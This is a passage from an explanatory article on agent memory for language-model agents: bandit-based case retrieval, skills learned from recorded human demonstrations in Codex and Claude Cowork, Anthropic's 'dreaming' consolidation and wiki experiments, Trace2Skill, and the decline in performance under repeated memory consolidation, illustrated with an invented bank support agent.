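- the agent keeps trying every action in similar situations;
- its policy changes less and less.

Real work can violate these conditions. The model that rates the steps may make the same mistake every time, and those errors don't average out. A bank also won't let its agent keep ordering cards too early to measure how much harm that does. Even in text games, where an agent can experiment without doing harm, JitRL worked best with only 8 to 14 retrieved entries. Its estimates were unstable with fewer entries, and retrieving more brought in irrelevant entries.

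### CASCADE: trying out uncertain cases

An agent that always reuses the case with the best record may overlook a newer, better one. *CASCADE* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats choosing a case as a contextual bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines. The gambler gets some information before each pull and afterwards sees only what the chosen machine pays. In CASCADE, the machines are stored cases, the information is the new task, and the payout is success or failure.

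An embedding search first narrows the store to a few candidate cases. A second, small model scores each one by its predicted success plus a bonus for uncertainty, which makes rarely tried cases more likely to be chosen. The agent reads the case with the highest score. The system then updates the small model from the result and stores the new attempt if it succeeded.

Guo and colleagues measure the agent by its regret, the amount by which it falls short of an agent that always gives the best possible answer. They divide the regret into two parts:

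regret = (best possible result − expected result with the best stored case) + (expected result with the best stored case − expected result with the case retrieved)

The first bracket is the coverage gap and the second is the retrieval regret. If the bank's agent retrieves the cracked-card case for a theft, the coverage gap is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the retrieval regret is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Most of the shortfall comes from the search, so a larger store would hardly help.

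CASCADE guarantees that total regret grows more slowly than the number of tasks, so the average regret per task approaches zero. For the coverage gap, the proof assumes that similar tasks have similar solutions, that similar tasks recur often enough and that the frozen model always has some chance of success. For the retrieval regret, it makes the usual assumptions of bandit theory, including that the retriever's neural network is large enough. It also assumes that what counts as a right answer stays fixed, so the guarantee doesn't cover old cases that fail after the bank changes its procedures.

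The guarantee can also require a very large number of tasks before it becomes useful. If tasks vary in d independent ways, with d above 1, the bound on the average coverage gap shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/d), where T is the number of tasks. Halving the bound takes four times as many tasks when d is 2 and about a thousand times as many when d is 10.

The experiments give a better idea of what learned retrieval is worth in practice. These are success rates with open Qwen3 models of about 30 billion weights:

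| Task | No stored cases | Cases found by similarity | Cases chosen by CASCADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about hospital records, answered by writing code | 20.8% | 44.0% | 55.8% |
| Factual questions, searching a copy of Wikipedia | 35.4% | 45.9% | 50.1% |
| Factual questions, searching the web | 50.6% | 53.3% | 66.5% |

On 12 tasks that need only a single answer, such as medical diagnosis or writing a database query, CASCADE averaged 66.7%, compared with 63.8% for similarity search. Learning which case to use therefore seems to help more when the agent has to take many steps. It doesn't help at all if there are no successes to learn from, as on a medication task where every method failed with a model of 4 billion weights.

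### When retrieval fails

Sometimes the store has no suitable lesson. *Memento-Skills* reports that its agent never used most of the skills it had learned from GAIA's training questions on the test questions, which were too different. Skills carried over better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in eight academic subjects, where a skill from one biology question often fitted another. The agent answered 38.7% of those test questions correctly, compared with 17.9% for a version that couldn't improve or add skills.

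In other cases the lesson exists but the search misses it. The lesson may be listed below the loaded part of the index, or its description may be poor. In CASCADE, the embedding search never changes, so if it leaves out the right case, the small model that learns from feedback can't choose that case.

A search can also return a lesson that resembles the task but doesn't help. In an invented example from *Memento-Skills*, a customer asks about a refund and the search returns a case about password resets, with a similarity of 0.91 out of 1. To reduce such mistakes, the team trained its skill search on artificial requests, some that fitted a skill and others that used the same vocabulary but needed a different skill. In tests on real tasks, keyword search put an appropriate skill first 29% of the time, an ordinary embedding search 53% and the trained search 58%.

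The agent's success rate was 50% with keyword search, 79% with embeddings and 80% with embeddings that had additional training, so the switch to embeddings helped far more than the training. With the trained search, the agent must have solved at least 22% of the tasks without an appropriate skill ranked first. Evidently, a capable model can often ignore an unsuitable skill or manage without one. A skill for a similar task may be harder to ignore, because the instructions for a cracked card look reasonable for a stolen one.

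Loading every stored lesson would avoid missing any, but too much text weakens each instruction. Claude Code will load a CLAUDE.md file of up to 4 megabytes, but Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines because the model follows longer files less reliably. Its documentation gives no measurements of this effect. It also warns that if two rules conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily. In Memento, the share of accepted answers fell only from 78.5% with four cases to 78.1% with 32, so the extra cases were mostly useless rather than harmful.

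A correct lesson in the context window may still have no effect, because the model treats its notes as information and can fail to act on them. For rules that must always hold, Anthropic recommends a hook, a small program that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before the agent uses a tool. The bank could use a hook to block any replacement order while the stolen card is still active, whether or not the agent has read its notes.

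## How can a person teach an agent by showing it a task?

The bank's agent learned from a failed case that it should freeze stolen cards. A supervisor who knows the procedure could show it to the agent instead. The supervisor handles one stolen-card case in the bank's card software while a program records the screen, the clicks, the typing and perhaps a spoken commentary. A language model turns the recording into a skill, which the agent reads in later sessions like any other skill.

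Imitation learning also starts from recordings of people, but it uses them as training data. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, training adjusts the weights θ so that the recorded actions become more probable:

maximise Σₜ log π(aₜ | cₜ; θ)

Here aₜ is the person's action at step t, and cₜ is the task and what was on the screen up to then. With a recorded skill, θ stays the same and the skill becomes part of cₜ. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) argues that skills suit the web better, because a model trained on raw clicks learns details such as button positions, which change constantly. With a skill, the agent can instead find a field by its label. One model can also write the skill and a cheaper one can use it.

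In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) connect this to programming by demonstration, the subject of a book Lieberman edited in 2001. Classic programming-by-demonstration systems recorded a user's actions, then inferred loops and generalised values, so that people could automate a task without writing code.

### Record & Replay in Codex

OpenAI added Record & Replay to its Codex app on 18 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes. It works only on Macs and needs Computer Use, the feature that lets Codex operate other programs. At launch it was not available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. The company's guide, OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, recommends it for tasks with stable steps and a clear criterion of success, such as filing an expense. The procedure is as follows:

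1. The user selects "Record a skill" and edits a suggested prompt, ideally adding the goal and any inputs that may differ next time.
2. Codex asks for permission to record. The user approves and performs the task while Codex observes the actions and the contents of the windows.
3. The user stops the recording as soon as the task is complete, so that unrelated tidying up doesn't end up in the skill.
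4. Codex inspects the recording and drafts a skill.
5. The user reads the draft and asks for changes, for instance to add a naming convention or explain a decision.
6. In a new thread, the user asks Codex to use the skill and supplies the new values, such as a different date range for a report.

The draft covers when to use the skill, what inputs it needs, what steps to follow and how to verify the result. For the supervisor's recording, it might contain the following:

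| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| When to use it | A customer reports a stolen card |
| Inputs | Customer number, card number |
| Steps | Open the customer's record, freeze the card, order a replacement by courier |
| How to verify the result | The old card's status is "frozen" and the new order has a reference number |

Codex reads the skill as context and does the task with whatever tools are available, which may include a browser or a plugin that the person never used. It doesn't repeat the recorded clicks, despite the feature's name. If the bank moves the "freeze" button, the instruction still applies, whereas a macro that clicks a fixed spot on the screen would fail.

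### Record a Skill in Claude Cowork

Anthropic released a similar feature a month later. Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) reported on 21 July that it was reaching subscribers through Cowork, the part of the Claude desktop app in which an agent carries out office tasks. According to Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, the feature is available only on Macs and only with the Pro, Max and Team plans. A recording can last about ten minutes and includes the user's voice unless the microphone is off.

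Claude then shows a card with the proposed skill, which the user can read before saving or dismissing it. If the recording overlaps with an existing skill, Claude proposes an update to that skill, which can prevent the agent from having two competing procedures. Anthropic doesn't retain the video or audio, but it keeps some screenshots until the user deletes the task. Both companies warn users not to show passwords or other sensitive data. It would be safer for the bank's supervisor to record with a test account, since a real case would put a customer's details on the screen.

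Saved skills also load in Claude Code if the user signs in with the same account, according to Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude*.

Neither company has published an evaluation of its recording feature. The evidence on how well this kind of teaching works comes from research systems.

### From clicks to instructions

A raw recording is hard for a model to use. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ShowUI-Aloha*, describe an open-source system that converts one into written steps:

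1. A recorder saves video at 30 frames per second and logs every mouse and keyboard event. Typing "GITHUB" into a search box produces a dozen entries, one for each press and release of a key.
2. A program merges these entries into a single typing action. It also combines the press and release of the mouse button into one click and removes duplicates.
3. For each action, the system takes a picture of the full screen and a close-up, and draws a red X where the person clicked.
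4. A model that can read images describes what is on the screen, what the person probably intended, what they did and what should happen next.

A click at position (886, 1068) becomes "Click the search bar in the taskbar", and the expected result is that a search window will open. The model guesses the person's intention from the pictures.

### What one recording leaves out

A demonstration conveys some things better than a written prompt does. *Syll* (2026), which describes a personal automation system, lists four: the phases of a task, the visual cues, when to wait, and what the screen should look like after each action. But the recording in our example doesn't show whether the supervisor sent the new card by courier because the bank always does that after a theft or because this customer was about to travel. It also doesn't show why the supervisor skipped an optional identity check, or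 what to do if the freeze fails.

An agent can do worse with a demonstration than without one if it mistakes an incidental value for a fixed one. In two of the tasks that Xing and colleagues tested, the demonstration contained colours or coordinates that didn't match the task. The agent passed both tasks every time without a demonstration and failed both every time with one.

The simplest remedy is to ask the person. *OmegaUse-SOP* (Xiao, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese technology company Baidu in which the user marks the recorded values that should change from task to task and adds rules that the screen doesn't show. In *AppAgent-Claw* (2026), a person or another agent reviews the recording and confirms which text inputs may safely vary, while the sequence of actions stays fixed.

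Anthropic suggests that people explain their reasoning aloud as they demonstrate a task, including why they skip a step or how they choose between two options. If the supervisor says "she's flying tomorrow, so I'm using the courier", the model can write into the skill when to use the courier, instead of a rule to always use it.

A second recording can have a similar effect. If the next customer's card goes by ordinary post, the model can see that the delivery method varies, but it still has to work out what the method depends on. The browser system in *Scalable Behaviour Cloning* combines several attempts at the same kind of task into one skill. It uses the successful attempts to support the main procedure and the failed ones to identify missing preconditions and possible ways to recover.

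Rare cases are the hardest to cover, because a supervisor can't wait for a freeze to fail to record it. A written rule is often enough, and corrections can add cases that nobody foresaw. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends trying a new skill on a genuinely different example, correcting the result by hand and then adding only the general lesson to the skill. For example, if the agent sends a card by courier to a customer who lives next to a branch, the supervisor should explain when the bank pays for a courier rather than just add an exception for that address.

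Studies in two other settings support this advice to test and revise. *TutorialGUI* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 procedures and background notes that a model had extracted from software tutorials. The average success rate rose from 19.9% to 25.9%, but much of the gain came from one mathematics program, and the agent did worse in three others. Results improved when the researchers tested the procedures in the software, refined them and kept only those that worked.

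*ReSkill* (2026) tested whether a single demonstration helps an agent that writes and revises task plans for a robot. On multi-stage tasks, the agent reached its first success sooner with the demonstration, but on two simple stacking tasks the demonstration saved no time. The best plans with and without a demonstration differed by only one success in eight trials, and plans became reliable mostly through revision after failures. The comparison was slightly unfair to demonstrations because each attempt with one was compared with the better of two attempts without one.

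### How much demonstrations help

Xing and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled test. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 85 tasks in Google Slides, three times under each of five conditions, and a program checked the finished slides. On the 42 tasks with precise descriptions, demonstrations made no significant difference, and the agent passed between 86% and 88% in every condition. On the 43 tasks with vague descriptions, such as "add contact information to slide 3", it passed 33 without a demonstration and 39 with one whose steps were grouped under subgoals. A demonstration therefore seems to help by supplying what the request leaves out. The study tested only one model in one application, and each demonstration showed the same task the agent then had to do.

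*Work2Skill* (2026) comes closest to the commercial products, because it turns human screen recordings into skill files. People recorded themselves successfully completing 350 tasks, each taking a minute or two on average. A model examined each recording and wrote a skill, and the same model then attempted the task with and without it. On 64 office and everyday tasks, the researchers also tested the skills on changed versions, for example a flight to another city on another date. The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed in full:

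| Model | Recorded task, no skill | Recorded task, with skill | Changed task, no skill | Changed task, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.4% | 48.4% | 37.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.2% | 50.0% | 45.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 9.4% | 20.3% | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.3% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 12.5% |

All four models improved on both versions. GPT-5.5's gain shrank from 25 points to 9 on the changed tasks, but mainly because it did better on them without a skill. The smallest gains in the table amount to only four tasks. On the other 286 tasks, which involve more general computer use, gains ranged from 1.4 to 7.7 points.

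An agent's success also depends on which model writes the skill. GPT-5.5 completed 48.4% of the 64 recorded tasks with its own skills and 39.1% with skills written by the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The smaller model's completion rate rose only from 12.5% to 14.1% when it used GPT-5.5's skills, so better instructions couldn't make up for how poorly it carried them out.

Skills written from a less complete recording helped much less. When the recording lacked the screenshots, the button names or the keyboard log, GPT-5.5's later success rate with the skills it wrote fell by 14 to 22 points. In the worst case, it did barely better than the agent without any skill.

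*UI-Mate* (2026), from Tencent, reports larger gains on long tasks. On 33 office tasks, one demonstration raised the complete success rate from 17.2% to 35.4%. On 30 general computer tasks, the average score rose from 40.3% to 65.8%, although the agent did worse on four of them. In one task from a separate set, the agent had to choose which bullet a video-game character fires. Without a demonstration, it changed a single copy of the character in one level and treated the task as complete. The demonstration led it to the template the game uses to make every copy.

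These results are less relevant to products like Codex than they look. Tencent had trained the model to use demonstrations, and the demonstrations for the 33 office tasks were successful runs by a stronger agent on the same tasks. Demonstrations may help less when the model lacks that training or when a person's recording shows a slightly different task.

*OS-Marathon* (2026) found that a structured demonstration helped a general-purpose model with long, repetitive work. An agent using GPT-5 completed 41.2% of subtasks with a demonstration and 25.3% without one.

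### Full recordings and summaries

Raw mouse and keyboard events make poor instructions for an agent. Xiao and colleagues tested this on five tasks in a program for designing solar power plants. An open Qwen model completed two of the tasks when given a low-level log of an expert's actions, and all five when the same actions were rewritten as described steps. This was a small case study, and it counted a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded.

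The differences are smaller once the actions are readable. In the Google Slides test, the agent passed 37 of the vague tasks with a flat list of steps and 39 with the same steps grouped under subgoals. A difference of two tasks is too small to establish that grouping is better, but one task shows how grouping might help. When asked to make a title and subtitle consistent, the agent succeeded every time without a demonstration. It failed every time with the flat list, confusing the title steps with the subtitle steps, and succeeded in two of three attempts with the grouped steps.

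*Work2Skill* compared its skills with step descriptions in the style of ShowUI-Aloha, made from the same recordings. On the 64 recorded tasks, the descriptions lowered Opus 4.8's success rate from 42.2% to 34.4%, while the skills raised it to 50.0%. The size of the gap calls for some caution because the researchers were testing their own method against a text-only adaptation of a rival. A list of actions can fail to convey that one step must wait for others. In one booking task, for example, the agent had to reserve a table for ten and deal with three fallback restaurants before confirming. With the step descriptions, it made the main booking but left the fallbacks unfinished. The skill included an instruction to delay confirmation, and with it the agent met all eight requirements.

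Shortening a demonstration can also remove useful information. Tencent's team found that when UI-Mate was given the whole demonstration at once, it lost track of its current step and began following steps from later stages. It worked better with a checklist of all the subtasks and detailed steps for only the current one. Including every recorded step of that subtask worked better than extracting only the key actions.

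This fits with the finding by Zhang, Lin and colleagues that agents often did as well with records of their past attempts as with lessons. An agent's own transcript already consists of commands it can reissue, whereas a person's recording must first be translated into commands. After that, the agent's ability to find the relevant part of the demonstration when it needs it seems to matter more than the brevity of the text.

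An agent may not copy every step of a demonstration, even a detailed one. In *JustRUA* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed robot after seeing either 16 selected images from a demonstration or a long text record of the movements. It dropped fewer objects with either one than with no demonstration. When the task was to add a tile to a row, both the images and the text led it to pass the tile from one arm to the other, which it never did unaided. But it didn't copy the last step, in which the demonstrator's robot grips the tile upright before pushing it into place, and it knocked over the row both times.

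## What happens when an agent reorganises its memory between tasks?

By the summer, the invented bank's memory store has three entries about stolen cards. The agent wrote the first after its failed case in March, and the second in April, when a search failed to find the first. The third came from the supervisor's demonstration. Two other entries give different courier delivery times, two days and three days, because the bank changed couriers in May.

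The agent wrote each note during a single case, with only that case and perhaps a few old entries in its context window, so it had little chance of noticing a duplicate and no way to know that the courier would change. Anthropic's *Dreams*, the documentation for a consolidation feature, describes notes taken during work as local and incremental, and lists duplicates, contradictions and stale entries as the results.

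An agent with outdated notes can perform worse than one with no memory. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which facts changed after an agent had stored them. An agent that only added notes scored 0.21, while one without memory scored 0.31. An agent that gave priority to the newest entry also scored 0.21.

An agent can't learn some lessons from a single session. Suppose six customers phone back over two months because nobody told them that freezing a card also stops payments from their phone. A different session handles each call, so each complaint looks like a one-off. A model that reads all six transcripts together can find the pattern. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) lists examples of what a later pass can find: recurring mistakes, workflows that several agents converge on, and shared team preferences.

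### Preparing before the question arrives

An agent can prepare while it waits for work. In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), Lin, Snell and colleagues at Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, measured how much this saves. Anthropic's engineers later cited the idea as background to dreaming.

Normally, a model receives a question q and the relevant text c together, and reasons about both with a budget of B tokens before giving its answer a:

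T_B(q, c) → a

With sleep-time compute, the model reads the text before anyone has asked a question. It draws conclusions that are likely to be useful and writes them into a new version of the text, c′. When the question comes, the model needs a much smaller budget b:

S(c) → c′, then T_b(q, c′) → a

The bank's agent could read the fee schedule overnight and work out what a courier delivery costs for each type of account. When a customer asks in the morning, it only has to look up the answer.

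Lin and colleagues separated the final question from the rest of each mathematics problem so that the model could study the rest in advance. On word problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the tokens at question time. With the largest token budgets, however, ordinary reasoning did slightly better, perhaps because the prepared text contained conclusions irrelevant to the question. The method also saved tokens for three of the four reasoning models tested on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but OpenAI's o1 gained little.

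More preparation increased accuracy by up to 13% on the word problems and 18% on the competition problems. But when the model prepared several versions of the text and read them all, five generally worked better than ten.

Whether preparation saves money depends on how many questions share the same text. Lin and colleagues assume that a token costs ten times as much when somebody is waiting for the answer. If preparation takes S tokens and N questions follow, the average cost of a question is

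S/N + 10b

Suppose the bank's agent uses 30,000 tokens to study the fee schedule, which shortens its reasoning from 1,000 tokens per question to 200. If each preparation token counts as one unit and each reasoning token as ten, a question takes 10,000 units without preparation. With preparation, a single question takes 32,000 units, but ten questions average 5,000 each. Preparation lowers the total from the fourth question on. In the experiment, the average per question fell by up to a factor of 2.5 when ten questions shared a text.

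The questions also have to be predictable. Lin and colleagues used another language model to estimate how likely each question was, given the text, and found that preparation helped most with the most likely ones. For example, a bank can prepare for questions about delivery times much more easily than for every question about an inherited account.

The text in these experiments was a mathematics problem, and everything in it was true, so they don't test memory drawn from experience. An agent's own notes may be wrong, so a pass that reorganises them also has to check them.

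### How dreaming works

Dreaming applies the same idea to a memory store. It is a feature of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the harness for its customers. Anthropic announced it at its Code with Claude conference on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Mahes, an Anthropic product manager, introduced it there as a research preview. The documentation still lists it as one, although it now works with models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2.

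A dream, as Anthropic calls a single run, works as follows:

1. A developer selects one existing memory store, between 1 and 100 past sessions, and the model that will do the work. Optional instructions can steer the model, for example towards preferences in coding style and away from one-off debugging notes.
2. The system copies the store. The original stays unchanged throughout.
3. The model reads the stored notes alongside the transcripts. It merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value and adds new patterns that it finds.
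4. The developer receives a separate, reorganised store and can attach it to future sessions in place of the old one, use both, or delete it.

For the bank, the result might look like this:

| Before the dream | After the dream |
|---|---|
| Three entries on stolen cards, from March, April and the demonstration | One entry that covers the freeze and the replacement |
| "Courier takes two days" and "Courier takes three days" | "Courier takes three days (since May)" |
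| No entry about phone payments | "Tell the customer that a freeze also stops payments by phone", based on six calls |

In the second row, the latest value is right if the bank changed couriers, but wrong if the agent misread a delivery date in its most recent case. The notes alone can't show which happened, but the transcripts may, which is a good reason to read them too.

A dream usually takes from a few minutes to a few hours. Anthropic charges the chosen model's normal token price, so the cost rises roughly in line with the number and length of the transcripts. The company recommends starting with a small batch. Instructions work only at a general level. Asking for a change to one particular sentence usually has no effect, so the developer has to edit the new store directly. A dream that fails or is cancelled leaves a partly written store, so a program that attaches new stores automatically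 should first check that the dream finished.

A busy support desk may reach the limit of 100 sessions in a morning. Its developers then have to choose which transcripts to include, or run several dreams in a row on the same notes, and repeated rewriting can damage the notes.

In Anthropic's launch post, one customer, the legal AI company Harvey, reported that completion rates rose about sixfold in its own tests. Its agents remembered things like workarounds for particular file types. Anthropic doesn't describe the tasks, how many there were, or the agents Harvey used for comparison. Since a completion rate can't exceed 100%, the agents must have started at about 17% or less. A note explaining how to get round one recurring obstacle, such as a file type the agent couldn't open, could produce a jump of that size. The figure may also include the benefit of having any memory at all, so it doesn't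 measure what dreaming adds to ordinary notes.

### Correcting a wrong note

One of Anthropic's November 2026 experiments tested whether dreaming can correct a mistake. 机器之心 describes a run of *Pokémon Red* in which Claude had to get through Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A player who steps off a ledge near the entrance lands back on the road they arrived by and can't climb back up.

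Claude used a nearby building, the Pokémon Center, as its landmark, and wrongly noted that the building was east of the mountain. When it next left the building, it concluded that Mt. Moon was already behind it and marked the cave as finished in its notes. A few steps later it fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude decided that it had merely walked too far west and didn't correct its note about the building.

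Anthropic then ran a dream on the folder that contained the wrong location. Claude compared the notes with the session's transcript, found the error and rewrote the entry. With the corrected notes, Claude walked straight back to Mt. Moon and eventually reached Cerulean City on the far side. With the original notes, it fell back to the earlier road three times. After the third fall it said it would stop, and continued only because the experiment's automatic reply told it to. It then went back to the previous city for supplies and never reached Cerulean City.

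The dream had no information that the playing agent hadn't once had. Their results probably differed because Claude used the note to interpret each new event during play, whereas the dream checked the note against the events. But this is a single case, and Anthropic already knew that the folder contained a mistake, so it doesn't show how many wrong notes a dream would miss or how many correct ones it would make wrong. A dream also depends on the transcript containing the truth. If the bank's card system had displayed a false status, the transcript would include it, and checking the note against the transcript would only confirm the error.

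### Building a wiki

Dreaming can also restructure memory. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the experiments, divides an agent's memory into four layers: the raw transcripts, the notes, pages that organise knowledge by topic, and a short text that the harness loads at the start of every session. The third layer can be a wiki, a set of linked pages that Claude writes and maintains. An agent can start on one page and follow the links to what it needs.

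In the largest test, Anthropic used the internal documents of Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. The collection holds about 350,000 files and 420 million tokens, far more than fits in any context window. Agents running on Opus 5 explored the files over 128 sessions. They wrote and corrected pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the original documents. Each session built on earlier ones, and the agents coordinated through a shared log.

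Anthropic then asked 25 questions about the collection and scored the answers by the share of grading criteria they met:

| What the agent could use | After 2 sessions | After 128 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki only | 13% | 48% |
| Wiki and search | 54% | 61% |
| Search only, with no wiki | 53% | 53% |

The wiki clearly improved with more sessions, but even after 128 it was less useful on its own than a search tool. Together they scored 8 points more than search alone, a modest gain on a set of 25 questions. The combination also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question, but building the wiki took tokens too. If each session used a million, which is only a guess, the agents would have to answer 6,400 questions to save as many tokens as they spent building it.

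A wiki helps more when an answer depends on several documents. Anthropic tested this with legal work from the Harvey LAB benchmark and a set of merger documents. One test had 24 questions about a merger. More than half required information from several files, and many also called for judgement or arithmetic. On questions of this kind, Claude met 87% of the criteria with the wiki and 73% with search alone. When a wiki page already brings the relevant clauses together, the agent doesn't have to find each one again.

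In another legal task, where a search could find most of the required facts, each in a single file, the wiki made no clear difference. In a third task, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a 68-page wiki of 203 kilobytes. It had written down everything in great detail and summarised nothing, so a reader might as well have opened the original documents.

These experiments differ in their models, data and scoring, as 박정환 points out, so their percentages can't be used to rank memory designs overall. Still, they suggest that a wiki is probably worth building for the bank if staff often ask questions that draw on card rules, account terms and past complaints at once. It's unlikely to help them find the price of a replacement card, which appears in one line of one document.

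### What the dream should keep

The instructions for a dream can matter as much as the amount of work. In a simulated company acquisition, Claude had to write a brief from a set of contracts and was scored on whether the brief described their terms correctly. The first instructions for the wiki were basic and left out its purpose. Several agents added contract terms to one shared table at the same time, overwriting each other's entries. The resulting brief contained 41 of the 57 required facts.

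Anthropic then had Claude examine the failures, propose better instructions and rebuild the wiki. In the new version, each contract had its own page, written by a single agent that quoted the terms word for word. The next brief contained all 57 facts, according to Lorica. Claude had revised the instructions after seeing what it missed on the same task, so new contracts would be a fairer test of the improvement. The experiment also shows that condensing isn't always the right goal, because lawyers often need a contract's exact wording.

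A dream also selects what goes into the text that every session loads, such as Claude Code's MEMORY.md index. An error there reaches every session, and space is limited, so much of the work is keeping the text short by moving details into other files and linking to them. A link helps little if the harness loads the wrong notes. Lorica describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six entries, selected before it received the task. The right rule was among them in only 40 of the 154 cases where one was available.

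### From many transcripts to one skill

Dreaming produces a store that the agent still has to search or browse. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Skill*, condense many transcripts into a single skill instead, so the agent doesn't have to choose among hundreds of separate lessons. The team comes from Alibaba and several universities. Its method has three stages:

1. An agent attempts a large set of tasks with a first version of the skill, and a program marks each result as right or wrong.
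2. Separate copies of the model each read one transcript and propose a change to the skill. For a success, the model looks for useful habits. For a failure, it can open the files, compare the result with the correct answer and test a possible fix. If it can't explain the failure, it proposes nothing.
3. The model merges the proposals in groups, then merges the results, until one remains. It prefers changes that several transcripts support and drops those that fit only one case. A program rejects edits to files that don't exist and holds back edits that conflict.

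If the model merges four proposals at a time, 64 proposals become 16, then 4, then 1. At the bank, a dozen transcripts might lead to the proposal to freeze a stolen card first, and only one to the proposal to ask customers to spell their street. Probably only the proposal about freezing the card would survive all three rounds.

The main experiment used 200 spreadsheet tasks to develop the skill and 200 others to test it. The starting point was a spreadsheet skill that Anthropic publishes, and the agents ran on two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. The table shows the share of test tasks that each completed:

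| Skill in use | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 19.0% |
| Anthropic's skill | 48.3% | 9.7% |
| Anthropic's skill, revised from the larger model's transcripts | 69.8% | 30.8% |

Anthropic's version helped the larger model but halved the smaller one's success rate. The revision improved both, even though its lessons came only from the larger model's attempts. In a separate test on questions about scanned documents, a skill based on 50 examples raised the larger model's accuracy from 70.3% to 92.5%.

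In the paper's most striking result, a skill written by the smaller model raised the larger model's score on a set of questions about Wikipedia tables by 57.65 points, from 23.7% to 81.4%. The lower score came from using a weak draft that a model had written without any transcripts. With Anthropic's skill, a good one written by people, the larger model scored 74.7%, about 7 points less than with the smaller model's skill. Some revisions made performance worse. One that used only successful transcripts lowered the larger model's score on the same questions by 10 points.

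Ni and colleagues also compared merging with the more usual approach of editing a skill after each transcript. With skills built from the same failed attempts, the larger model completed 65.8% of the tasks using the merged skill and 61.8% using the one edited step by step. The smaller model did slightly better with the merged skill on this test but worse on two broader spreadsheet measures. The gain in speed is more certain, since the copies can read all the transcripts at once. Merging took about 3 minutes, while step-by-step editing took about an hour. Merging also prevents an early edit from influencing how the model interprets every later transcript, which can happen when the skill is edited step by step.

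The method would be harder to use in deployment because its analysis of failures relies on correct answers, which come with a benchmark but are usually unavailable at a support desk. It also favours common patterns, which is risky where rare cases matter. The bank's agent may meet a certain kind of fraud once in a thousand calls, and the merge could discard the only lesson about it. The bank would be better off keeping that lesson as a separate entry in the memory store, where a search can find it.

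## Why can repeated consolidation make memory worse?

A single merge can drop the bank's only lesson about a rare fraud. An agent that consolidates after every batch of cases merges its notes hundreds of times a year, and each merge starts from the text produced by the last. Zhang, Lin and colleagues, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Tsinghua University, found that under repeated consolidation, memory usually improved an agent's performance at first, then helped less, and in some cases made it worse than having no memory.

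### Correct solutions, faulty lessons

Their main test uses puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. The model sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and writes a short program that applies it. The puzzles come from six families, which differ in the shapes the rule affects, such as the largest shape or the shapes inside a frame. The researchers could therefore see when a lesson mixed up two families.

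Across their experiments, they compared three ways of turning the same attempts into lessons:

- **One pass over everything.** The model reads all the attempts together and writes its lessons once.
- **One pass per task type.** The model does this separately for each type of task, and the lists of lessons go side by side into the memory.
- **Streamed updates.** The attempts arrive in small batches, and the model revises its existing lessons after each batch, as an agent at work would have to.

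A lesson can be bad because the attempt behind it was bad. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues gave the model the correct solution to every puzzle, so any drop in performance would have to come from how the model turned those solutions into lessons.

GPT-5.4 solved 19 of the puzzles without any memory, but only about 54% of those 19 after ten rounds of streamed updates based on their solutions. With lessons from one pass, it still solved nearly all of them. But across ten repetitions of the experiment, it solved an average of 70% after one pass and 56% after streamed updates, so one pass also lowered performance.

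The starting figure of 100% is inflated, because the researchers picked puzzles that the model had solved, and some of those successes may have been lucky. A fairer test used a larger set of 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least half the time. Its mean accuracy on these was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after the first pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after the tenth. The first drop is too small to mean much, but the second is too large for lucky selection to explain. After the tenth pass, the model failed 13 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs.

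Other tasks showed similar declines. On the household chores in ALFWorld, agents scored 17 to 38 points lower with streamed updates than with one pass. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined until the test ended at 100. On WebShop, an agent using Agent Workflow Memory, the method that stores routines, had a success rate of 0.64 with routines from 8 examples but 0.20 with routines from 128, the same as without memory.

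A capable agent in charge of its own notes might be expected to avoid this. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, full freedom to inspect, revise and delete its memory, and tested it on 50 puzzles as the updates went on:

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
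| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The highest of many scores is partly luck, so the drop from the best score to the last overstates the decline. It's safer to compare the first and last columns. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solved five fewer puzzles at the end than at the start, GLM 5.2 solved the same number, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved four more. So memory didn't always lower the final score, but all four models would have scored higher if the updates had stopped much earlier.

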